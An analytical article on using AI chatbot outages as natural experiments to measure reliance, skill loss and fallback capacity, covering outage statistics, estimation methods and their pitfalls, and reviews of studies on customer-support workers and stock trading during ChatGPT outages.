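# AI service outages as natural experiments on human and organizational dependence

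## What an outage can reveal about dependence, and what it cannot

An AI service outage is a period in which a chatbot, or the model behind it, is unavailable or seriously degraded for many people who did not choose to stop using it. Most people and firms that use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) access it over the internet rather than run it on their own machines, so a failure at the provider can cut off many users at once.

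AI outages interest researchers because heavy users of AI differ from people who avoid it. They may be younger, busier or better at their jobs, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of the tool itself. An outage takes the tool away from people who would have kept using it, ideally at a time that has nothing to do with them. That makes it a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that removes or grants something almost at random, so that they can estimate its effect. But the timing is sometimes related to the users, and even when it isn't, a fall in output can have several quite different explanations.

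### How the service reaches its users, and how it fails

A person may use a model through a chat application, which is a website or phone app for typing questions. A company may connect its own software to the same model through a programming interface, or API, so a customer-service tool can run on Claude without its users knowing. Programmers increasingly use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which carry out programming tasks over many steps. These routes can fail separately. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's status page (2026) listed the chat application as degraded while the API and Claude Code worked normally.

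*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the chain of machines behind each route at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a server with spare capacity, and an inference engine, running on a cluster of graphics processors, holds the model and computes the answer. The paper sorts 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 by cause and traces about 60 percent to the inference engine, where the most common problem was requests timing out. About 96 percent of the incidents affected a single endpoint, an address at which customers call a model. The typical serious failure therefore leaves other models on the same platform running.

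Outages can also start outside the model. On 20 April 2026, an overload in the system that authorizes requests caused errors and login failures for some ChatGPT users for an hour and forty minutes, with the worst effects in South America, India and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Failures can also degrade a service without stopping it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49.8 percent of the Microsoft incidents studied showed up as poor performance, 35.7 percent as failed deployments and 14.5 percent as invalid output. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other cloud services. A worker who gets slow or garbled answers for an hour before anyone declares an outage has already lost some use of the tool.

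### How often it happens

Providers publish their availability as a percentage over the past 90 days. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and Anthropic reported 99.4 percent for its chat application. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (2026) converted these figures to roughly eight and 13 hours of lost service. The figures change quickly. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) had reported 98.82 percent, or about 25 lost hours. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centers, reported about 20 hours of disruption to the Claude API in the 90 days to late April and called that substandard for business use.

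These percentages depend on how outages are counted. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI distinguishes major outages, which most users experience, from partial ones, and counts each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. Between February 2023 and August 2024, ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage, or 2,744 after this weighting. If OpenAI calculated the 2026 figure the same way, ChatGPT's eight hours could represent as many as 26 hours of partial outages. OpenAI also warns that it averages availability over all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a particular customer's availability that quarter may have been much better or worse.

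A second source is Downdetector, a site run by the measurement company Ookla where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla analyzed 3.72 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It called a day a high-signal disruption day when a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the combined count for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two.

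This count mixes unreliability with growth in users, so it does not show an eightfold rise in failures. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40 percent of the period, and those months pull its median down. Once its users multiplied, a fairly modest fault could reach the threshold. ChatGPT has a high median, so it needed a very large spike, like the roughly 68,000 reports of 2 December 2025. I would not try to separate unreliability from growth using these numbers alone.

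Downdetector can also malfunction during the outages it is used to track. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records that the site was degraded for about 22 hours from 18 November 2025, when the network company Cloudflare failed. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same failure disrupted ChatGPT.

The most complete record so far is a registry by Wu (2026), in *AIDA* (AI Incident and Disruption Archive). Wu gathered 8,189 raw reports from January 2025 to October 2026, drawing on status pages, engineers' post-mortems, web archives, outage trackers, news and developer forums. Many described the same event (the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets during one outage of its Kimi model), so Wu merged them, leaving 5,868 incidents at 30 providers. Only 3,085 of these occurred at the 17 companies that build the models.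 Most of the rest are failures of cloud and network services, which Wu collected as controls.

Wu then kept the model companies' disruptions that mattered to developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, which left 709 disruptions totaling 2,586.5 hours. OpenAI had fewer than Anthropic, 175 compared with 303, but its disruptions added up to slightly more time, 887 hours compared with 838. Readers could not infer this from Ookla's count alone.

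The registry's incident counts depend on how each company reports its outages. It lists 579 incidents for Kimi and four for Alibaba's Qwen, a gap that probably has more to do with record-keeping than with engineering. Ninety-five percent of vendors' status reports give no cause. Among the developer disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent came from a cloud supplier, 20 percent from a deployment or configuration change, 19 percent from overload, 15 percent from software bugs and 14 percent from network routing. Nobody knows whether the disruptions without a stated cause follow the same pattern.

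### Reliance, skill loss and fallback

A researcher needs to know both when a service failed and what to look for in people's work, where three quantities are often confused. Reliance is use of a service that changes what a person or organization produces. Skill loss is a decline in what people can do on their own. Fallback capacity is what they can still deliver without the service, whether through their own skill, other people's help, a rival service or a manual procedure. Dependence is reliance with too little fallback capacity, so that losing the service pushes output below an acceptable level.

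A simple identity keeps these apart. The outage drop is output with the tool minus output while the tool is down. Adding and subtracting the unaided baseline, which is what the same people produced before they had the tool (or what comparable people without it produce now), splits the drop in two:

outage drop = (output with tool − unaided baseline) + (unaided baseline − output during outage)

The first bracket is the gain from the tool. The second is the shortfall below the baseline, and a negative shortfall means that people kept some of their gain. Take three workers who each used to finish 10 tasks a day:

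| Worker | With tool | During outage | Outage drop | Gain from tool | Shortfall below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 11 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 14 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Worker A has lost no skill and has apparently learned something from the tool. Worker B may have lost some skill. Worker C's output drops as much as B's but stays above its level before the tool arrived, so a large drop alone doesn't show that skill has decayed. It doesn't establish dependence either, because that also varies with how much work the employer needs. If the employer needs 12 tasks a day, A falls short in an outage despite having lost no skill, but B does enough if the employer needs only seven.

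The identity is always true because the baseline cancels out of the equation, but for the same reason it can mislead. An outage reveals only the drop. The baseline has to come from another source, and old records become outdated as people gain experience and their tasks change. Some workers have no baseline from before they used AI. One student in the diary study by Oh and colleagues had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that it was possible. It would be inaccurate to call this a loss, because the student had never acquired the skill.

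Worker B's shortfall of two tasks could have several causes, even with a perfect baseline. B might have put one task off until tomorrow and spent an hour reloading the page, or B's notes and templates might be stored in the chatbot. When Oh and colleagues asked 10 frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days, participants postponed or abandoned tasks, misjudged how long work would take, and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. The researchers interpret these gaps as signs that people had reorganized their work around the tool, and they explicitly reject skill degradation as an explanation.

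The study's own interviews partly conflict with that. All 10 participants said that using language models had impeded their skills, and a junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study shows that several causes operate at once, but it measured no output and recruited people because they depended on the tools, so we can't tell from it how much each cause contributes to a shortfall.

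### Comparing an outage with an ordinary day

Nobody can observe what people would have produced if the service had stayed up, so researchers estimate it. One way is a matched-window comparison, which compares output during the outage with output in the same hours on comparable days. Suppose a service fails on a Tuesday from 2 pm to 5 pm and programmers release 20 programs in those hours. In the same three hours on comparable days, they released 28, 30 and 32, an average of 30. The rate ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67, so output during the outage was one third below the average for comparable days.

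The main difficulty is choosing comparable days. Wu uses the same hours one to five days earlier and, separately, the same hours on the same weekday one, two and three weeks earlier. Wu discards any window that overlaps another AI incident or a public cloud failure, and drops the outage if fewer than two clean windows remain. A further check is a placebo test, which treats the outage as if it had happened a day earlier and looks for an effect that should not be there. These checks can cast doubt on an apparent effect. For example, forced sales of collateral on crypto lending markets ran far below normal during outages, but in some comparisons they were already low beforehand, and Wu leaves the shortfall unexplained.

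Difference-in-differences adds a second group that the outage should not affect. Suppose users of an assistant go from completing 14 tasks to 11 during an outage, while colleagues who never use it go from 10 to 9 because the afternoon is slow. Subtracting the one task lost to the slow afternoon leaves an estimated effect of two tasks. This works only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the outage. It also assumes that the outage doesn't affect the colleagues, which is doubtful in a shared office. Some participants in the diary study turned to other people for help when they couldn't use the chatbot, and whoever answers those questions gets less done too.

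### What can go wrong

The most common problem is dilution, where the measured effect shrinks because many people in the data never used the failed service. Public records of trades or software releases don't show who subscribes to which service. If one worker in five uses a service, and each of those loses half their output when it fails, total output falls by only 10 percent.

Partial outages shrink the measured effect further. On 12 February 2026 a faulty deployment disrupted ChatGPT for 20 minutes, and OpenAI (2026) reports that successful requests fell by about 35 percent at the peak. If 35 percent of the users in the example lost access, the 10 percent fall would become 3.5 percent, which is easy to miss in noisy data. A study of the whole population could therefore find no effect even if a few users were severely affected.

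The start of an outage can also be hard to pinpoint. Chu and colleagues show that user reports of the ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024 began climbing at about 17:30, but OpenAI's official investigation began at 17:56. A study that used the official time as the start would count about 26 minutes of disruption as part of the pre-outage period.

When Claude goes down, a programmer who switches to ChatGPT within a minute may lose almost nothing, and the data will then show little harm. That is a correct measure of dependence on Claude, because ChatGPT is a real fallback, but a very poor measure of dependence on AI in general. The fallback also disappears if rival services fail together, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026.

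Studies that stop measuring when the service returns will overstate the damage, because they miss the rebound, the extra output that follows an outage when people catch up. If a team loses three tasks on Tuesday and does two extra on Wednesday, the outage prevented one task and delayed two. In Wu's data on crypto-trading software, the fall is one third on the day of a long outage but about 15 percent over four days.

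Strict comparison rules greatly reduce the number of usable outages. Wu merged the relevant disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI into 404 episodes. For the lending-market comparison, 198 of these had enough clean windows on nearby days, and only 98 had enough on matching weekdays. At least one model company is having problems during about one hour in seven, so ordinary hours are getting hard to find.

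Some outages happen because people are busy, which is the most awkward problem with treating outages as natural experiments. On 10 February 2026, paid ChatGPT plans began failing at 8:03 am Pacific time and kept failing for about 105 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explains that one group of servers had not regained its full capacity after an earlier reallocation, and that morning's demand exceeded the capacity available. The users' own workload helped cause the outage, so its timing was not random.

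Suppose a worker normally finishes 14 tasks in a morning with the tool, but would have finished 16 on an unusually busy morning and finished only 11 because of an outage. The outage reduced output by five tasks, but a comparison with ordinary mornings would show a drop of three. Such a comparison can also overstate the effect. If demand was high because people had switched to the tool from another system that had failed, their output would have been low even without the outage, and the comparison would wrongly attribute all of the drop to it. Matching on weekday and hour accounts for regular weekly patterns, which Chu and colleagues found to be strong in failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for a morning that is unusually busy for that weekday and hour.

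A better remedy is to study only outages with a cause on the provider's side. The 12 February outage qualifies because a routine update had deleted a setting that the system needed to route requests. Even so, its timing was not random, since engineers choose when to deploy updates and this one went out early on a Thursday afternoon. Researchers can rarely sort outages this way because 95 percent of status reports omit the cause.

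### Hours are not weeks

The 709 disruptions in the registry lasted a little over three and a half hours on average. People can wait that long. They answer email, go to a meeting, or do work that doesn't need the tool, so a small measured loss may show only that the work could wait until evening. In a two-week outage, the postponed work comes due, and colleagues who could cover for one afternoon have their own jobs to do.

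But a long absence, unlike a short one, also gives people time to relearn old methods, hire help, or move their work to another supplier. One participant in the diary study expected that a year without language models would bring more discussion between people. The loss per day could therefore grow or shrink over time, so multiplying an afternoon's loss by the number of afternoons in a month gives an unsupported estimate.

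Skill loss is slower still, and a single outage shows people's ability at only one date. To see a decline, researchers would need to observe the same people doing similar work in several outages, months apart. If a worker completed 11 tasks in one outage and 9 in another a year later, with nothing else changed, that would be much better evidence of fading skill than a poor result in a single outage.

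## Customer-support workers who kept part of their gains when the assistant failed

In 2020 and 2021, a large American software company gave some of its customer-support workers an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) reports from company records that during the tool's occasional outages, the workers still finished chats faster, on average, than they had before they got it. This is a retained gain, which is output during an outage that stays above the unaided baseline. If the tool had eroded the workers' skills, they should have been slower during outages than before they got it.

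### The company and its tool

The workers answered technical questions from owners of small American businesses, often about payroll, taxes or access to an account. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which the worker spent diagnosing the problem. The records cover 3 million chats handled by 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these workers, 1,636 used the assistant.

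The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The supplier trained the model further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best-performing workers. During a chat, the assistant showed the worker, but not the customer, possible replies and links to the company's technical documents. The worker could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too little training data.

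After a small randomized pilot in August 2020, most workers who got the tool received it between November 2020 and February 2021. Each first needed three hours of training, which only two people gave, so members of the same team started at different times. About 5 percent of a typical team had access in October 2020, and 70 percent did by January. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the tool with workers who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but using the date when a worker's team first got access gives almost the same estimate of the tool's effect on chat length.

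With the tool, workers resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15 percent rise from 1.97. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed no measurable improvement. Workers in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The best workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower customer ratings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where weaker support workers benefited most and the top performers' service got worse.

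### How the outage test worked

An outage can show which customer-support workers have learned from the AI assistant and which merely copy its replies, because the two groups can look the same while it is running.

The supplier wrote technical reviews of its most serious failures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these to identify when outages affected a large share of chats. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions, normally 30 to 40 percent, rose to almost 100 percent.

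The researchers then compared chats from before the workers had the tool with each of two sets of later chats: those held while the tool was working and those held during outages. They adjusted both comparisons for the individual worker, the calendar month and the worker's months of experience. For each week since a worker received the tool, they estimated the difference from the last week without it. They measured chat length because the company had only monthly figures for the share of problems solved.

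The table shows every third week, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers mean shorter chats.

| Weeks since receiving the tool | Change with tool working (minutes) | Change during outages (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 (−4.6 to −3.6) | −3.5 (−10.7 to 3.8) |
| 3 | −4.4 (−5.1 to −3.8) | −2.9 (−8.1 to 2.4) |
| 6 | −4.3 (−5.1 to −3.5) | −7.8 (−11.4 to −4.2) |
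| 9 | −3.6 (−4.5 to −2.8) | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| 12 | −3.5 (−4.5 to −2.5) | −2.0 (−7.9 to 3.9) |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that chat length fell by 15 to 25 percent during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working. That summary is generous, because only three of their 13 weekly estimates, for weeks 6, 7 and 9, show a fall of at least 15 percent during outages. The simple average over all 13 weeks is a fall of 3.7 minutes, or about 9 percent of a 42-minute chat.

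They put more weight on how the effect grew. Workers who had used the tool for a month were hardly faster in an outage than before they got it, while workers with longer exposure were clearly faster. On average, chats in outages were 1.6 minutes shorter than the baseline in weeks 0 to 5 and 5.5 minutes shorter in weeks 6 to 12. But the growth was far from steady. Chats in outages were 0.8 minutes longer than the baseline in week 5 and 7.8 minutes shorter in week 6, and by week 12 the estimate was no longer distinguishable from zero. This would be an unusual pattern for learning, since people don't usually acquire a skill in one week and lose most of it in the next six.

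The effect also varied with how closely workers followed the suggestions in their first month. The third who followed them most saved an average of 4.9 minutes per chat during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no improvement for the third who followed them least, though the weekly estimates for this group are erratic, ranging from 9.4 minutes slower in week 0 to 8.9 minutes faster in week 12, with no estimate for two weeks. Losing the tool is unlikely to explain the 9.4-minute slowdown, since these workers had only just received it and mostly ignored it. Perhaps the few chats they handled in those outages were unusually hard.

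### The outage drop in minutes

These estimates fit the identity that splits an outage drop into the gain from the tool and the shortfall below the unaided baseline. Counting minutes saved per chat as output makes the baseline zero:

| Weeks since receiving the tool | Gain from tool | Saved during outage | Outage drop | Shortfall below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.6 |
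| 6 to 12 | 3.8 | 5.5 | −1.7 | −5.5 |

During outages in the first six weeks, workers lost 2.8 of the 4.4 minutes that the tool saved them and kept the other 1.6. This is consistent with partial learning, although none of the six weekly outage estimates differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

The second row implies, oddly, that workers were 1.7 minutes faster without the tool than with it. This is possible, since reading suggestions takes time, but if the tool slowed experienced users down, its benefit on ordinary days should have shrunk, and it shrank only a little. More likely, the chats during outages were different, or the estimates are too noisy to show the size of the retained gain.

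A company can also depend on the assistant even if its workers keep part of their gains without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer working hours. If it had cut its staff by that much, an outage in the first weeks would have left it short of workers.

### Had the workers learned?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers who kept part of their gains during outages had learned from the assistant. They also found that the least and most skilled workers wrote more alike after the tool arrived, which could mean that the weaker ones were picking up the stronger ones' habits. As they acknowledge, this is weak support. Text copied from the tool would produce the same convergence. A better test would compare what the two groups wrote during outages, when they had no suggestions to copy.

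The most serious problem is the small amount of outage data. The paper's sample sizes imply that workers handled between 3,600 and 37,000 chats during outages, out of the 1.18 million they handled after receiving the tool. Even the higher number provides less information than its size suggests, because everyone working during the same outage faces the same conditions. If one outage fell on a quiet morning with easy questions, hundreds of chats would look fast. The standard errors account for similarities between chats by the same worker but not between workers in the same outage, so the confidence intervals should probably be wider.

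The outages may also have come at unrepresentative times. The crash of 10 September was unrelated to the support workers' performance. But in November 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the outages were "not necessarily random" and that different kinds of chats might explain the large estimates. Their 18 November 2024 version omits "not necessarily random" but keeps the warning about different chats.

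Some workers probably still had the tool during the outages. A crash could affect only one server, or it could cut off people who logged in afterwards but not colleagues who were already signed in. The researchers selected periods of disruption, so their outage sample can include chats in which workers still received suggestions. This would exaggerate the gain that workers kept without the tool, but it can't explain why the estimated gain was larger during outages than on ordinary days.

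Support workers also improve with practice. Those who never got the tool went from resolving about 1.8 problems per hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months. The analysis adjusts for experience, but perhaps not fully. In the outage comparison, chats had already shortened by 2.1 minutes over nine weeks before the tool arrived. If that trend had continued in a straight line, it would account for about 1.6 of the 3.7 minutes saved on average during outages, and 2.3 of the 5.5 minutes in weeks 6 to 12. Over the same nine weeks, chats shortened by 3.4 minutes for the workers who later followed the suggestions most closely, compared with 0.3 minutes for those who followed them least. So part of the difference between these groups may predate the tool.

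Departures could distort the measured growth in gains over time. The analysis compares each worker with their own past, so a worker who was always fast doesn't count as improving. But the estimates for later weeks include only people who were still there. If those who learned least tended to quit, the average gain would rise with exposure even if nobody improved. The tool seems to have affected who stayed, as departures fell by about 40 percent among workers with less than six months' experience. About 300 of the workers who used it had no earlier chats on record, so they had no unaided baseline.

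The outage test measures only speed, and workers without suggestions might have closed some cases before solving them. The monthly records can't show whether they did. This matters most for the top performers, who had the least to learn from the tool and whose quality slipped slightly while using it. If anyone's skill was declining, it may have been theirs, but the test doesn't separate workers by skill.

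These problems give little reason to think that workers had become slower than they were before they got the tool. The study is good evidence against a large loss of speed within about three months, but much weaker evidence of how much workers learned.

### Tools that suggest and tools that finish the task

The support workers were well placed to learn because they read the customer's problem, saw a possible reply, decided whether to use it and then watched the customer react. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is why the workers who followed the suggestions most closely improved most, since a worker has to try a suggestion to find out that customers respond well to it. The workers' previous training had been a short weekly session with a manager, who often just told them to reduce their handling time.

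Many current systems do much more of the work than tools that only make suggestions. A programmer can give a coding agent a fault to fix and get back a repaired program, having seen few of the steps in between. The programmer doesn't have to judge proposed steps, run the tests or deal with the errors. This suggests that users learn less from tools that do the whole task than from tools that make suggestions, and that they would keep less of their gains during an outage.

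The argument is plausible, but the study can't test it because everyone used the same suggestion tool. The finding about close followers is partly evidence against it. Someone who hands over a whole task follows the AI completely, so if following were enough to learn, these users would learn the most. The argument holds only if people learn from steps that they see and carry out themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some support for this in their draft of 6 November 2024, from mathematics teaching, where students benefited from trying problems on their own before seeing a language model's answer. Some later experiments have also found that people do worse unaided work after using AI.

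A user can, however, study finished work and ask a current system to explain it, whereas the GPT-3 tool was not built to give explanations. A programmer who reads every change carefully might learn as much as the support workers did, but careful reading takes time, and people often hand over a task to save time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that they studied one tool in one company, with a fairly stable product, so a good answer learned in November was probably still right in February. What workers learned would go out of date sooner if their product changed every few weeks.

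Alibaba's support service uses both an assistant for workers and a chatbot for customers. The assistant drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat, and Ni and colleagues found that workers also replied faster in the later stages, when it was no longer active. The workers may have retained a gain from the assistant, or they may only have benefited from a better start to the same conversation. Customers talk to the chatbot first, and workers see only the cases it fails to resolve. If the chatbot went down, workers would also have to handle the cases it normally resolves, and those hired since it was introduced may have had little practice with them.

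## ChatGPT outages and stock trading

Stock markets provide far more data for studying outages than the customer-support company could. The New York Stock Exchange's Trade and Quote database records trades in American shares to the millisecond, so researchers can match an outage that began at 12:41 pm to the trading just before and after it. Because thousands of companies' shares trade at once, researchers can also compare a company that published news that morning with one that didn't. But the database doesn't show who was using ChatGPT, so any effect on its users is diluted by the trades of everyone else.

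Researchers used outages to study stock trading before ChatGPT was released. In *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, Eaton, Green and colleagues (2021) compared outages at Robinhood, which caters to inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional brokers. A broker's outage stops customers from trading through that broker, whereas a ChatGPT outage removes just a source of information and advice, so it can affect the market only by changing investors' decisions.

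### Eight outages in 2023

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that significantly fewer shares were traded while ChatGPT was down. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, writes that the study covers eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to about four hours. Chong reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports a fall of roughly 6 percent. Both articles come from the university where the researchers did the work, and neither Chong nor Lee explains the difference.

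Trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began. If investors had been placing orders through ChatGPT, trading should have dropped at once. The delay makes more sense if they used it to read company reports and could keep trading for a while on what they had already learned. The true delay may be longer, since an outage can begin before its official start time.

Volume fell more at companies that had released news just before or during an outage, and at companies with many transient institutional investors, which are funds that hold shares briefly and trade often. These contrasts work like a difference-in-differences comparison, so they are better evidence than the overall fall, but they aren't conclusive. Trading in such companies probably varies more anyway, so a general lull could affect them more.

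Cheng and colleagues also found that price impact, which is how far a share's price moves in the direction of a trade, fell during outages. If the price keeps rising after someone buys, the buyer may have known something that the seller didn't. The variance of returns, a measure of how much prices swing, fell too. An earlier version of the paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), also reports a narrower bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share, say $99.95, and the price at which the dealer will sell it, say $100.05. Dealers lose money to customers who know more than they do, and they widen the gap to make up for it. A narrower gap therefore suggests that fewer well-informed people were trading.

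From this, Cheng and colleagues infer that ChatGPT had been helping some investors to trade on information. They also report that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, meaning that a share's price better reflects the state of the company's business. To study this, they needed to know which companies' investors used AI most, which in the 2024 version they estimated from how much each company's trading changed during the outages. With only eight outages, the estimate for any single company must be very noisy.

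### Is a 10 percent fall plausible?

Running the dilution calculation backwards gives the share of trading that ChatGPT users would have needed to account for.

| Users' cut in trading | Share of volume needed for a 10% fall | Share needed for a 6% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 12% |
| 25% | 40% | 24% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% |

The later adoption figures make the 10 percent column look demanding. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that nearly half of 2,175 surveyed retail investors (individuals trading their own money) used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. *Experts urge caution about using ChatGPT to pick stocks* (Edwards, 2025) describes a survey of 11,000 retail investors in which only 13 percent used AI to select stocks. If users accounted for 13 percent of trading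 volume, they would have had to cut their trading by 77 percent to produce a 10 percent fall in volume, or by 46 percent to produce a 6 percent fall.

Professional investors adopted AI faster. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, tested whether AI readings of company conference calls helped explain hedge funds' trades after controlling for ordinary financial data. By this measure, 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40 percent in 2023 and almost 60 percent in 2024. But a fund that runs transcripts through the API once a quarter would count as a user, and it could ignore a two-hour failure of the chat application. Automated trading programs may not need a chatbot. Wu found that trading bots on cryptocurrency markets kept trading at close to their normal rate during AI outages.

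The required share could be lower than the table suggests, because when an investor decides not to buy, the trades dealers would have made to pass those shares along don't happen either. Even so, 10 percent seems high for the effect of a chatbot that was at most nine months old.

Lin compared it with earlier research on power cuts, in which stock trading fell by 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5 percent of American electricity customers. That fall was 6 to 14 times the percentage of customers without power, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Either those customers traded far more than average, or something besides the loss of electricity contributed to the measured fall.

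With only eight outages, chance could also affect the result substantially. Suppose that volume in a two-hour window typically differs from its recent average by 15 percent for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The average over eight such windows would typically be off by 15/√8, or about 5 percent. A 10 percent fall would barely stand out from this noise, and a 6 percent fall would not. As with the support chats, adding more companies helps little, because they all share the same eight windows. The outages can support the claim that some investors were using ChatGPT to make decisions, but there are too few of them to estimate how many with any precision.

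### Twenty-one outages and the individual investor

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) examined 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024, totaling 2,120 minutes of trading time. Eleven of them fell between February and August 2023, so the two studies share some events and don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI's reports gave a cause for 11 of the 21, such as a software bug or a power failure at a data center, and none of those causes was related to the stock market.

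The study compares trading in each company's shares during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time on the previous five trading days. It covers 2,340 companies and focuses on retail investors. The database doesn't label their trades, but brokers often execute retail orders away from the exchanges at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. A purchase at $20.098, for example, probably came from an individual.

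| Measure | What it captures | Change during outages |
|---|---|---|
| Retail volume | Shares traded by individuals | −5.6% |
| Retail trade count | Number of their trades | −6.3% |
| One-sidedness | How far buying outweighs selling, or the reverse | No significant change |
| Price impact | Price movement in a trade's direction over the next five minutes | −15% |
| Effective spread | Cost of trading at the dealer's price | −4.4% |
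| Co-movement within industries | Share of price variation that follows one common pattern | From 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Co-movement across the market | The same, for all shares | From 17.0% to 11.4% |
| Short-term volatility | Size of price swings within five minutes | −9% |
| Market-wide volatility | Size of swings in the average of all shares | −27.5% |

The size of the fall in retail volume is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, of about 1 to 10 percent. The study also discards time intervals with fewer than ten retail trades. This may hide part of the fall, because an outage that reduces trading pushes more time intervals below that limit.

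A bigger problem is the choice of comparison days. The study compares the outage of 20 March 2023 with the week before, which was exceptionally turbulent because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed on 10 March. The outage of 26 December 2024 ran from 2 pm until the market closed. Its comparison days include 18 December, when the Federal Reserve announced an interest-rate decision at 2 pm and share prices fell sharply. The afternoon of 26 December would have looked calm by comparison even if ChatGPT had been working. These two outages make up 15 percent of the outage time. One of the study's checks drops outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but it keeps comparison days that did.

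In a placebo test by He that moved each outage a day earlier, the estimated effects were not statistically significant. However, the estimated falls were still 43 percent as large as those for the actual outages in trading volume and 58 percent as large in the number of trades, so some of the measured drop may have begun before ChatGPT failed.

I find the result for market-wide volatility the hardest to accept. Retail investors are only part of the market, and they made about 6 percent fewer trades. I struggle to see how this could have reduced volatility across the whole market by more than a quarter. A simpler explanation would be that the comparison days were unusually turbulent.

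### Better information or shared overreaction?

Both studies found that price impact and volatility fell during outages, but their explanations are opposite. Cheng and colleagues think informed investors were trading less. Xiaoxue He thinks ChatGPT normally gives many retail investors similar answers, so they overreact together, and that an outage interrupts this.

Prices in the following days could show whether ChatGPT helps investors understand news or makes them overreact together. Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $104. In the first case, the price should rise quickly to about $104 and stay there. In the second, it might jump to $107 and then fall back. Both would increase volatility on the day, so volatility alone can't distinguish them.

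He looked for such reversals and found that on ordinary days, prices fell for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling but had recovered three to five days later, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This pattern weakened during outages, though most of the differences are only marginally significant. The placebo test casts more doubt on the weakening, because over five days the pattern weakened more in the placebo outages than in the real ones.

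The results for buying, however, offer some support for the theory that the paper argues against. On ordinary days, prices tended to stay higher for days after heavy retail buying, as they should if the buyers were well informed. When ChatGPT was down, returns in the three days after heavy buying were significantly worse. The paper's text reports no significant effect of outages on the buying side, but its table shows this one, which is statistically the clearest outage effect in that comparison.

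The evidence that retail investors traded in step is also weak. Their trading did not become less one-sided during outages, as it should have if ChatGPT had been pushing them to the same side of the market. Their balance of buying and selling fluctuated 1 to 2 percent more during outages, which Xiaoxue He attributes to a wider range of opinions. But the balance also fluctuates more by chance when there are fewer trades, just as ten coin tosses give a lopsided result more often than a hundred. With 6.3 percent fewer trades, random fluctuations would grow by about 3 percent.

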